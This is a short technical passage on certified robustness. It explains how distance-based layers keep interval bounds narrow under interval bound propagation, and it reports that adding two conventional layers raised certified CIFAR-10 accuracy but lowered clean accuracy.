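Distance units combine with IBP much more easily. Zhang, Cai and colleagues' distance layers output intervals no wider than those of the pixels, so the conventional layers above them start from narrow bounds. There are only two conventional layers, with a tanh activation between them, which limits how much the widths can compound. Adding these two layers raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.12 points but lowered clean accuracy from 56.80% to 50.80%.
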